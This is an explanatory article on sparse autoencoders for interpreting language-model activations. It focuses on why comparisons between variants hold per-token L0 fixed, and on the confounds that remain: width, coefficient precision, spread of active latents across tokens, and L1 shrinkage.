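# Per-token L0 as the matched sparsity axis in comparisons of activation decompositions

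## Sparse autoencoders, L0 and reconstruction scores

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of thousands or even millions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, and researchers have proposed many variants since 2023.

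When two methods decompose the same activations, it is hard to tell which did better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) points out that nobody knows the "true features" of a language model, so nobody can check a dictionary against them, and the field relies on proxy measures. The most common proxy is how accurately each method reconstructs the activations when both have the same L0, the average number of active parts per token.

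### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied two Pythia models, with activation vectors of 512 numbers in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger.

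Such a list can sometimes be read one entry, or neuron, at a time, but often a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction instead of its own neuron. A feature here is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is Korean". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the effect in tiny networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right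 angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because the directions are no longer all perpendicular, one active feature looks like weak activity in others. This interference is a small problem if features are rarely active together. A space with n dimensions holds only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

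In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation on this picture might be a sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the general claim as an ordering, with far fewer features active at any moment than there are neurons, and far fewer neurons than features in total. This remains a hypothesis about language models, and Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether models really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

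### The equations, and one token worked through

An SAE looks for those directions without any labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a code f, which has one number for each unit of the SAE. These units are the latents. Its decoder turns the code back into an approximation of x:

f = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of W_enc measures how strongly x points in one direction, and adding b_enc gives the latent's pre-activation. The activation function σ then sets most of these values to zero. Each column of W_dec is one latent's dictionary direction, and the decoder adds the weighted sum of these directions to its bias b_dec. Some papers don't subtract b_dec in the encoder, which makes no real difference because b_enc can absorb it.

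Latents differ from features because a latent may capture a feature, a mixture of several, or nothing anyone can identify. Many older papers use "feature" for both.

The number of latents is the width of the dictionary, and it is normally much larger than the number of dimensions. Bricken and colleagues used dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

A toy dictionary can be much smaller, with four latents for three-entry activations, so it still has more directions than dimensions. Let x = (3, −0.7, 1) and b_dec = (1, −1, 0), so x − b_dec = (2, 0.3, 1). The encoder uses the same four directions as the decoder, and σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

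| Latent | Direction | Match with x − b_dec | Encoder bias | Pre-activation | Value in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.44 | −1.5 | −0.06 | 0 |

Latent 4 is an example of interference. Its match of 1.44 is higher than latent 3's only because its direction overlaps with those of latents 1 and 2, and the negative bias cancels this match.

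The code is (2, 0.2, 1, 0). Three latents are non-zero, so L0 on this token is 3. The reconstruction is (1, −1, 0) + (2, 0.2, 1) = (3, −0.8, 1), which differs from x by 0.1 in the second entry, so the squared error is 0.01.

If we keep only the two largest values, L0 drops to 2 and the squared error rises to 0.3² = 0.09. If we keep only the largest, L0 is 1 and the error is 1 + 0.09 = 1.09. In every SAE, using fewer active latents shortens the description of the token but makes its reconstruction less accurate.

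### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

L0 usually means the number of non-zero latents per token, averaged over tokens. The count can vary widely around that average. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, plotted the count for one of their SAEs and found a single active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The cluster of low counts came from the token that marks the start of each text, whose activation carries little information.

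L1 is the sum of the latents' absolute values, which is 3.2 in the toy example. Doubling every value in a code doubles L1 but does not change L0. Early SAEs were trained with an L1 penalty because the gradient of L0 is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimize it directly. The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of latent activations.

Fidelity also has more than one measure. The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared error over tokens, but its size depends on the scale of the activations. Dividing by the error of always guessing the average activation gives the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

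FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − mean(x)‖²

If the mean squared error is 0.2 and the activations have variance 4, FVU is 0.05 and variance explained is 0.95. When one direction holds most of the variance, a good score can hide poor reconstruction of the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a dictionary can explain 99.96% of the variance overall and still miss 33% of the variance outside that direction.

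Squared error also does not reflect where the error falls. An error of 0.3 in the first entry adds as much to the total as an error of 0.3 in the second, even if the model depends on only one of them. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same L0 (one active latent per example) and the same squared error, while each preserves some quantity that the other preserves less well.

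Researchers therefore also test the reconstruction inside the model. They run the model on text, put x̂ in the place of x at the layer in question, and record how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. The rise in its cross-entropy loss is the substituted loss, which many papers call delta LM loss. A related score, loss recovered, sets this rise against the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

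loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with x̂) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 10 with zeros. The reconstruction raises the loss by 0.2, so the loss recovered is 6.8/7, or about 97%. High percentages are easy to reach because zeroing a whole layer's activation is so destructive. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this formula, but that GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

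The choice of measure can change what a comparison shows. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for SAEs trained on Qwen3 models at target L0 values of 80 and 160. Raising the target from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the substituted loss.

### What decides which latents fire

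The main SAE variants differ in how they select the non-zero latents. In a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, a latent fires whenever its pre-activation is above zero, so the toy pre-activations (2.0, 0.2, 1.0 and −0.06) make latents 1, 2 and 3 fire. A TopK SAE, the design of Gao and colleagues, keeps the k largest values on each token, so with k = 2 only latents 1 and 3 remain non-zero.

BatchTopK relaxes the fixed count of k latents per token by pooling a batch of n tokens and keeping the n × k largest values. A token with many strong pre-activations therefore gets more than k latents, and one with few gets fewer. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the pooling.

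*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU for SAEs, which also uses thresholds. Each latent has its own learned threshold and is active only above it. A threshold of 0.5 would set latent 2 to zero and leave latent 1 at 2.0. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) introduced the Gated SAE, which splits the encoder into one path that switches each latent on or off and another that sets its size.

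### Reading a sparsity–fidelity plot

Each trained SAE gives one point on a plot with L0 on the horizontal axis and fidelity on the vertical. To get a curve, researchers train several SAEs of the same type and width and vary the setting that controls sparsity, which is k for TopK SAEs and the penalty weight for JumpReLU or Gated SAEs. The curve through the best points is the method's sparsity–fidelity frontier. Fidelity rises with L0 because more active latents allow a closer reconstruction, but the curve eventually stops being informative. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of dimensions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give 20 to 200 as the usual L0 range in *SAEBench*, a suite of SAE evaluations. Many papers plot an error on the vertical axis instead, either FVU or the rise in loss, so a lower curve is better.

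The vertical gap between two curves shows how much the methods differ in fidelity at the same L0. *Jumping Ahead* makes this comparison on the model Gemma 2 9B, where JumpReLU matched or beat TopK and Gated SAEs at a given L0. The curves can also be compared horizontally, to find the L0 that each method needs for the same fidelity. The Gated SAE paper used this comparison when it reported that a Gated SAE needed half as many active latents as a ReLU SAE.

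*ClasSAE* (2026) reports numbers for six SAEs. Five had a target L0 of about 380, while the sixth, Top-AFA, sets its own L0. One of the five, the Matryoshka SAE, is trained so that nested portions of its dictionary reconstruct the activation on their own.

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 383 | 0.986 | 0.014 |
| BatchTopK | 381 | 0.973 | 0.027 |
| TopK | 380 | 0.970 | 0.030 |
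| Matryoshka | 381 | 0.968 | 0.032 |
| Standard | 346 | 0.899 | 0.101 |
| Top-AFA | 1,184 | 0.991 | 0.009 |

At equal L0, JumpReLU reconstructs better than BatchTopK, leaving about half as much variance unexplained (FVU column). Top-AFA has the best score in the table, but it uses three times as many latents per token, so its score isn't comparable with the others. The standard SAE also missed the target L0. Having 34 fewer active latents may account for some of its lower score, but determining how much would require its score at a second L0.

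Unmatched points like these are common. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) trained eight kinds of SAE at their default settings, and L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808. A curve lets the reader compare methods at L0 values between the measured points. In a small synthetic test in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a TopK SAE had an L0 of 12.9. No L1-trained SAE had that L0, but two had L0s of 10.7 and 14.7, and both had roughly ten times the TopK SAE's reconstruction error. This is enough to conclude that TopK reconstructs better than L1 around that L0 in this test.

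Curves can also cross. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had a lower squared error than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels they tried (16, 32 and 64 active latents), but a better substituted loss only at 16. A claim that one method is better at equal L0 therefore needs to specify the L0 and the measure of fidelity.

### From a higher curve to a better decomposition

Arguments for new SAE designs rely heavily on plots of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues write that the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "has dominated recent SAE development", and newer work still focuses on it. For example, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin and Townsend, 2026) motivates a new activation function with a proof that it reconstructs better at matched expected sparsity.

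Few people care about reconstruction for its own sake, since they already have the original activations. The plots matter because they are used to infer that an SAE which reconstructs better than another at the same L0 is the better SAE, with latents closer to the truth. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lay out this inference in order to dispute it. The inference is based on superposition. If activations are sums of a few features, a dictionary with the right directions should rebuild them from a few latents, and a dictionary with the wrong directions should need more latents or make larger errors.

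The inference from good reconstruction to correct directions is weak. Gao and colleagues, who relied on such plots themselves, note in a footnote that an infinitely wide dictionary could hold a separate latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, but we would learn nothing from its latents about how the model organises what it represents. No one trains such a dictionary, but the example shows that the inference fails without limits on the dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

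## Why comparisons hold L0 fixed and what that leaves unequal

Reconstruction accuracy can't rank decompositions unless something limits how many latents they use per token. Activations in GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions, and any 768 linearly independent directions reconstruct them perfectly if all 768 can be active at once. The original coordinates or 768 random directions would work, so a useless dictionary can have the same zero error as a useful one.

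Problems appear well before L0 reaches the number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small with k as high as 512. Raising k at first made the latents' effects more focused, meaning that removing one changed the model's predictions for fewer output tokens, but this trend reversed at k = 512. Their narrowest SAE had 2,048 latents, so at k = 512 its average latent fired on a quarter of all tokens.

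### The case for L0

The main argument for using L0 as the limit is that it measures how much a person has to read. To explain what the model represents on one token, a person reads the label of each non-zero latent, so L0 is the length of the explanation. This only works if people can read the labels one at a time. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) calls this condition independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of a whole code has to be the sum of the explanations of its latents. An SAE meets it because its decoder adds directions together. If readers also had to consider how latents interact, 64 active latents would give them 2,016 pairs to think about.

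Information theory offers a second argument. *Role of homeostasis in learning sparse representations* (2007), a paper on sparse codes for images, assumes that each active unit carries at most λ bits. The length of the code is then at most λ times L0. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, apply similar reasoning to language models. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the SAE already, so the sender transmits only the code. Mean L0 is the cost of the message and squared error is the damage to it, which turns the sparsity–fidelity frontier into a rate–distortion curve, the standard way to compare compression methods. (They go on to argue that SAEs need a third axis, for how far each latent mixes several concepts.)

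L0 also has an advantage over the plain L1 penalty because rescaling the latents doesn't change it. The toy code in the previous section was (2, 0.2, 1, 0), with an L1 of 3.2 and an L0 of 3. If we make the encoder's outputs ten times smaller and the decoder's directions ten times longer, the code becomes (0.2, 0.02, 0.1, 0) and L1 falls to 0.32, but the reconstruction is the same and L0 is still 3. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that L1 can be made arbitrarily small in this way without any real gain in sparsity. Two common fixes are to set the length of every dictionary direction to 1, or to multiply each latent's value by the length of its direction before adding the values up. Rescaling doesn't change the corrected L1, but it still penalizes a strongly active latent more than a weak one.

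The penalty weight would be a poor axis because the same weight produces different sparsity on different models, and TopK SAEs have no penalty weight. To get JumpReLU SAEs with about 16, 32 and 64 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues needed weights of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. Experimenters can count the non-zero latents in every design, and in a TopK SAE they can set the number directly. Gao and colleagues list simpler model comparison among TopK's benefits for this reason.

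Recent papers still hold L0 fixed when they compare SAEs. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a new training method, makes all its comparisons at matched levels of L0. *ClasSAE* ranks only the SAEs that share a target L0, so it leaves Top-AFA out of the ranking. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) report in *AdaptiveK* that an SAE using more latents on complex texts has the best fidelity at equal sparsity. They discount rivals that match this fidelity only by using more than ten times as many active latents.

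### How researchers match L0

Matching L0 for a TopK SAE mostly means choosing k. L0 can fall below k when k is large, because the k largest pre-activations may then include negative ones, which many implementations set to zero. Gao and colleagues found that this almost never happens at reasonable values of k, but Yao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs often had fewer than k active latents at k = 640. In some designs, k applies to only part of the dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a variant in which a core group of latents is exempt from the selection, so total L0 is k plus the number of core latents that fire.

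BatchTopK's L0 needs to be measured again after training, because a fixed threshold then replaces the pooled selection. Bussmann and colleagues compute this threshold by averaging the smallest positive activation from each of several batches. Suppose two batches had cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6, so the threshold is 0.5. The first batch loses latents with activations between 0.4 and 0.5, while the second gains those between 0.5 and 0.6, and the losses and gains may not cancel. New text with stronger or weaker activations can shift L0 further. The shift may be tiny, as it was for BatchTopK in *ClasSAE*, but only measuring L0 can show this.

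SAEs with a sparsity penalty are harder to match on L0, because their L0 is an outcome of training. Researchers usually interpolate between SAEs trained with different penalty weights. Gao and colleagues did this to compare ReLU and TopK SAEs at an L0 of 128, drawing straight lines between runs on a plot with logarithmic axes. Suppose two runs have L0s of 100 and 200 and errors of 0.20 and 0.14. A straight line on ordinary axes gives an error of 0.183 at 128, while a straight line on logarithmic axes gives 0.176. The second estimate is exact if error follows a power law in L0. The two estimates differ by only 4%, but some published differences between SAE designs are also small.

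A cruder method is to pick the run with the nearest L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this when they asked people to rate latents, using the SAEs closest to 20, 75 and 150 active latents. Bussmann and colleagues object that the SAEs compared had significantly different L0s. The objection has some merit, since a 10% mismatch in L0 changes the error by about 5% in the interpolation example. But it doesn't apply to the main fidelity results for JumpReLU, which are based on whole curves.

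Another option is to put the target into the training loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest this penalty:

λ (L0 / target − 1)²

The penalty is zero at the target and grows on both sides of it. He et al. plot the trade-off for their Qwen3 SAEs against the target L0, so the plot doesn't show how close each SAE came to its target.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on synthetic activations, use a controller that works like a thermostat. At every training step it updates a running average of L0. If the average is above the target, the controller raises the penalty weight slightly, and if it is below, the controller lowers it. The size of the step is

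Δ = 0.0003 × g × tanh(10 × |average L0 − target| / target)

where g is normally 1 but drops to 0.01 when L0 is already moving toward the target, to prevent overshooting. With a target of 25 and an average stuck at 30, the relative error is 0.2 and Δ is about 0.00029. At that rate the penalty weight doubles in about 2,400 steps, out of roughly 195,000 in a full training run. This let them train L1 and JumpReLU SAEs at chosen L0s between 15 and 45, alongside BatchTopK SAEs with k set to the same values.

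### Width

A perfect match on L0 still leaves the size of the dictionary open. A latent picked from a long list carries more information than one picked from a short list, and we can calculate how much. If k latents are active out of M, the number of possible supports is the binomial coefficient C(M, k), so naming one of them takes

log₂ C(M, k) ≈ k log₂ M − log₂ k!

bits when k is much smaller than M. The first term is the cost of naming k latents one after another. The second is a saving, because the order doesn't matter.

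Take 64 active latents. In a dictionary of 16,384, which is 2¹⁴, each name costs 14 bits, for a total of 896. Subtracting log₂ 64!, which is about 296, leaves 600 bits. In a dictionary of 131,072, or 2¹⁷, each name costs 17 bits and the total is 1,088 − 296 = 792. The two SAEs have the same L0, but the wider one can convey 192 more bits per token through its choice of latents alone. If we matched them on these bits instead, the wider SAE would get only about 47 active latents. (Real latents fire at very different rates, so an efficient code would need fewer bits than this in both cases.)

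Gao and colleagues say that comparing squared error across widths is "not a fair comparison", because a wider dictionary is a looser bottleneck. They fitted a formula for the error of GPT-4 SAEs as a function of width and k. At k = 64, it gives a normalised error of 0.47 for 16,384 latents and 0.37 for 131,072. By the same formula, the narrower SAE would need nearly 400 active latents to reach 0.37, so an equal-L0 comparison between these widths would mostly measure the effect of width.

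In Gao and colleagues' extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent, the choice of latent carries all of the information. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a finite version, a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. L0 is 1, but identifying the active latent takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits, which is more than three times the number needed to identify 64 active latents out of 16,384.

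The sender-and-receiver argument for L0 doesn't account for this because it leaves out the work of interpreting the dictionary. Someone has to understand the latents before anyone can read a code, and a dictionary eight times wider has eight times as many latents to label. Whether the extra latents justify the extra labeling depends partly on how the SAE uses them, since a wider dictionary often splits a general latent into several specific ones.

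The simplest control is to give every method the same width, and careful comparisons do. Gao and colleagues compared activation functions at 32,768 latents, and Yao and colleagues used 16,384 throughout. But methods with equal width can still differ in how many of their latents ever fire. In *ClasSAE*, the share that fired at least once on the validation data was 71% for BatchTopK, 58% for JumpReLU, 46% for TopK and 38% for the Matryoshka SAE. BatchTopK therefore had nearly twice as many working latents as Matryoshka. JumpReLU had the best reconstruction of the group with fewer working latents than BatchTopK, so a larger effective dictionary can't explain its lead over BatchTopK.

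### Precision of the coefficients

L0 counts each active latent once, no matter how precisely the decoder needs its value. Suppose two SAEs both have 64 active latents, but one reconstructs well with each value rounded to 3 bits, while the other needs 8. Their coefficients then take 192 and 512 bits. This 320-bit gap is larger than the gap from making the dictionary eight times wider.

Researchers can measure the precision an SAE's coefficients need by rounding them more coarsely until fidelity drops noticeably. Ayonrinde and colleagues did this for SAEs trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Rounding to roughly 5 bits per non-zero value changed the squared error by about 0.0001, compared with a target error of 0.0150. For GPT-2 they assumed 7 bits.

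A linear decoder limits how much an SAE can gain from precise values. Each latent can only move the reconstruction along a single direction, however precisely its value is specified. A nonlinear decoder could in principle recover several unrelated quantities from one precise number, and L0 would then be a much weaker limit.

### Spread across tokens

Two SAEs with the same average L0 can distribute their active latents over tokens very differently. In a dictionary of perpendicular directions of length 1, for example, the squared error on a token is the sum of the squared strengths of the latents we leave out. Four latents might match token A with strengths 3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and four others might match token B with strengths 2, 2, 2 and 1.

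| Selection rule (k = 2) | Kept on token A | Kept on token B | Average L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 3, 0.2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 2.51 |
| BatchTopK | 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.53 |

TopK uses its second latent on token A, where it removes an error of only 0.04. BatchTopK uses it on token B, where it removes an error of 4. The dictionary and the average L0 are the same, but BatchTopK's error is almost five times lower.

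Real SAEs also gain from letting the number of active latents vary between tokens. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK at 16, 32 and 64 active latents on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. The two designs differ only in whether they select latents across a whole batch or separately for each token, so the gain comes from letting the count vary. Very little of it can come from the token that marks the start of a text, which needs only one latent. Their texts were up to 128 tokens long. At k = 32, the 31 latents that the first token of a 128-token text doesn't need would give each of the other 127 tokens about a quarter of a latent more.

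Yin and Townsend prove a bound on the effect of the spread when both codes rank latents in the same order. Let N be the number of latents that a threshold activates on an input, with an average of k. The expected errors of the threshold code and a TopK code differ by at most a constant times the standard deviation of N, times a factor that measures how unevenly extra latents reduce the error. If N never varies, the two codes are identical. If each extra latent removed the same amount of error on every token, moving latents between tokens would not reduce the expected error. The bound does not establish which code is better, and a threshold could in principle activate extra latents on tokens where they help little.

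TopK's fixed count also makes latents compete. Because exactly k latents are active on each token, a new one can switch on only if another switches off, so a latent may vanish even though the property it tracks is still in the text. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes this effect in a study of how adding adjectives to a prompt changes a noun's latents. Gao and colleagues themselves list the fixed count as a limitation and say that ideally they would constrain the average count instead.

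AdaptiveK takes the variation further by setting k, the number of active latents, according to a text's predicted complexity. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score texts for complexity from 0 to 10, then trained a linear probe to predict the score from the model's activations. A smooth S-shaped function converts the predicted score into a value of k between 20 and 320, so a text halfway up the scale gets 20 + 300/2 = 170 latents. The average L0 therefore depends on the mix of texts, and researchers have to measure it before matching it.

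In one illustration, AdaptiveK used between 103 and 394 latents depending on the text, while a TopK SAE always used 80. The upper figure exceeds the stated maximum of 320, so the illustration presumably comes from different settings. AdaptiveK used more latents than TopK even on the simplest text, so this example can't show an advantage at equal L0. The paper's frontier plots compare the methods at equal L0, and AdaptiveK has the lowest error on them across language models. Those results are for the last token of each text, and AdaptiveK also used complexity scores, which the rival SAEs did not. We can't tell from the plots alone how much of the gain comes from better directions and how much from better allocation.

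Some sparsity penalties discourage spread. The penalty with a target L0, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues write it, applies to each token separately. Averaged over tokens, it equals

λ [(mean L0 / target − 1)² + variance of the count / target²]

Training this way penalizes an SAE for variation in L0 across tokens, even when its average L0 is exactly on target. Two JumpReLU SAEs with the same average L0, one trained with this penalty and one with a plain L0 penalty, could therefore have quite different spreads of L0 across tokens.

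The same issue arises across layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of part of the network from its input. It gives each token one budget of K active latents shared across all layers, so some layers can use many and others few. A method that gives every layer the same number could have an equal total and still give some layers fewer than they need.

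Reporting the distribution of counts alongside the average would reveal all of these differences and show how long the longest explanations are. An average of 64 could mean 64 labels on every token, or 16 on half the tokens and 112 on the rest.

### Description length as an alternative axis

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose to replace L0 with description length, the number of bits needed to send the code. They give a simple upper bound:

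description length ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ M)

Here B is the number of bits per coefficient and M is the width. The bound includes bits for the order in which latents are listed, so it is somewhat higher than the exact count from the binomial coefficient. The table uses the exact count for four codes that all have an average L0 of 64.

| Code | Bits to name latents | Bits for coefficients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
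| 16,384 latents, 7-bit values | 600 | 448 | 1,048 |
| 131,072 latents, 7-bit values | 792 | 448 | 1,240 |
| 16,384 latents, 3-bit values | 600 | 192 | 792 |
| 16,384 latents, 7-bit values, 16 active on half the tokens and 112 on the rest | 571 | 448 | 1,019 |

An equal-L0 comparison treats these codes as equally sparse, although the longest is more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Width and precision account for nearly all of the difference. Uneven counts save only about 30 bits, so description length adds little when two SAEs differ mainly in the spread of their counts.

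For a published GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, the simple bound gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activation values at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The dictionary with one latent per possible text would take 2,006 bits, with 1,999 to identify the latent and 7 for its value. (The paper gives 13,993 because it multiplies by 7 where its formula adds 7.) That dictionary would rank first by L0 alone, but it ranks behind the GPT-2 SAE by description length.

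In a more practical test, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on MNIST with different widths and L0s but the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, while wide SAEs with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description was in between, and its latents looked like pen strokes that many digits share. Choosing the lowest L0 at equal error would have favoured the SAEs that had nearly memorised digits. This is encouraging for description length, but the evidence is one small image dataset, and the judgement that strokes are the right parts rests on how the latents look.

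The main objection to comparing two SAEs by description length is that they must first reconstruct about equally well, because accepting more error allows a shorter code. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore set a maximum error, train a group of SAEs that meet it, and then choose the one with the shortest description. They concede that their GPT-2 comparison is "slightly unfair", because the SAE explained 93% of the variance while the other two codes were lossless.

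L0 has the same problem in principle, since a lower L0 isn't an improvement if the error is higher. But a researcher can set k before training and can't set the error, so matching on L0 is much easier. Description length also requires a separate estimate of precision for each SAE. A practical compromise is to plot error against bits instead of L0 and compare whole curves, which requires no exact match on either axis.

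## Training with an L1 penalty and training with L0 control

Two SAEs with the same L0, width and spread can still reconstruct differently because their training losses differ. Early SAEs minimized squared error plus an L1 penalty. Most designs since 2024 limit the number of active latents more directly, and they usually reconstruct better at equal L0. Part of this improvement comes from more accurate latent values and is not evidence that the newer SAEs found better directions.

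### Shrinkage in a single latent

Take one latent whose direction has length 1, and an activation that lies exactly along that direction with strength x. If the latent's value is a, the squared error is (x − a)². An L1 penalty with weight λ adds λa, so training minimizes

(x − a)² + λa

Setting the derivative, −2(x − a) + λ, to zero gives

a = x − λ/2

With x = 10 and λ = 2, the loss is lowest at a value of 9, where it is 1 + 18 = 19, compared with 20 at the accurate value of 10. The reconstruction therefore has a squared error of 1, even though the right latent fires and its direction is exactly correct.

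The penalty subtracts the same amount from every active value, so weak values lose the largest share. If it subtracts 1, a strength of 2 becomes 1, and a strength of 1 or less becomes 0, so the latent never fires. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) derives this rule and notes that the Lasso, a regression method that uses an L1 penalty to select a few variables, shrinks their coefficients in the same way. The rule doesn't depend on how often the feature occurs. In the paper's SAEs on Pythia-70M, weakly active latents needed the largest proportional corrections, as the rule predicts, but frequently active latents also needed larger corrections, which the rule doesn't explain.

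They also found that reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations in five of the six layers. This overstates shrinkage somewhat, because an unbiased reconstruction is also shorter than the original if it misses anything. One that misses 19% of the squared length is only 90% as long. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the Gated SAE paper, use a measure that avoids this problem:

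γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂ · x]

If γ is 1, multiplying every reconstruction by a common factor can't reduce the error. If γ is below 1, the reconstructions are too small. For the latent with a value of 9 instead of 10, γ is 81/90 = 0.9.

### Why a lower L0 brings more shrinkage

In the one-latent case, a latent is inactive only if its match is λ/2 or less. To lower L0, researchers therefore have to raise λ, which also subtracts more from the activations of the latents that still fire. Suppose four latents with perpendicular directions match a token with strengths 10, 6, 3 and 1. The table uses the smallest λ that reaches each L0.

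| L0 | λ | Code with L1 penalty | Squared error | Same latents, accurate values | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 9, 5, 2 | 4 | 10, 6, 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 7, 3 | 28 | 10, 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 82 | 10 | 46 |

Both codes in each row use the same latents, so the difference in error is entirely due to shrinkage. This difference equals L0 × (λ/2)², which is 3, 18 and 36 in the three rows. It grows as L0 falls, even though the dictionary stays the same. Trained SAEs show the same trend. In the Gated SAE paper, the γ of L1 SAEs fell further below 1 as λ rose and L0 dropped.

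The table also suggests a simple remedy. If we train with λ = 2 and then keep only the two largest values, the code is (9, 5) and the error is 12 instead of 28. Gao and colleagues found that a real ReLU SAE trained with a low penalty, with TopK or a threshold added afterwards, sometimes beat one trained with a higher penalty to a similar L0.

An L1 penalty can also produce a worse set of active latents. A false activation of 0.1 adds only 0.1λ to the penalty but adds 1 to L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the example of a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. It might be 10 when the feature is present and up to 2 when it is absent. A plain ReLU lets the false activations through, and they use up L0 that other latents could have used. Lowering the encoder bias by 2 removes them but also cuts the true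 activation to 8, whereas a threshold of 2 removes them and leaves the true activation at 10.

An L1 SAE can therefore perform worse in an equal-L0 comparison because its active latents have the wrong values, the wrong latents are active, or its dictionary directions are worse.

### Separating selection from magnitude

In TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, the selected latents keep their full pre-activations. The main training loss is squared error alone, with no term that penalizes large activations.

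A Gated SAE keeps an L1 penalty but applies it only to the path that switches latents on or off. This path computes a gating value for each latent, which is active if that value is positive. A second path sets the magnitude of active latents, using the same encoder directions with a different scale and bias. Suppose a latent's match is 10, its gating bias is −3, its magnitude scale is 1 and its magnitude bias is 0. The gating value is 7 and the latent's value is 10. The penalty applies to the gating value, so it doesn't directly shrink the latent's value. With a match of 2, the gating value is −1 and the latent is off.

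Because an on/off switch provides no useful gradient, the loss includes another term to train the gating path. This term measures how well a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs the activation from the positive gating values alone. Freezing the copy stops these shrunken values from affecting the real decoder, and performance dropped when Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze it. The extra term increases the compute for each training step by up to 50%.

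The latent in this example is on exactly when its match exceeds 3, and its value is then the full match, which makes it a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 3. A Gated SAE with shared directions always computes the same kind of function as a JumpReLU SAE, so the two differ only in how they are trained.

### Training a JumpReLU threshold

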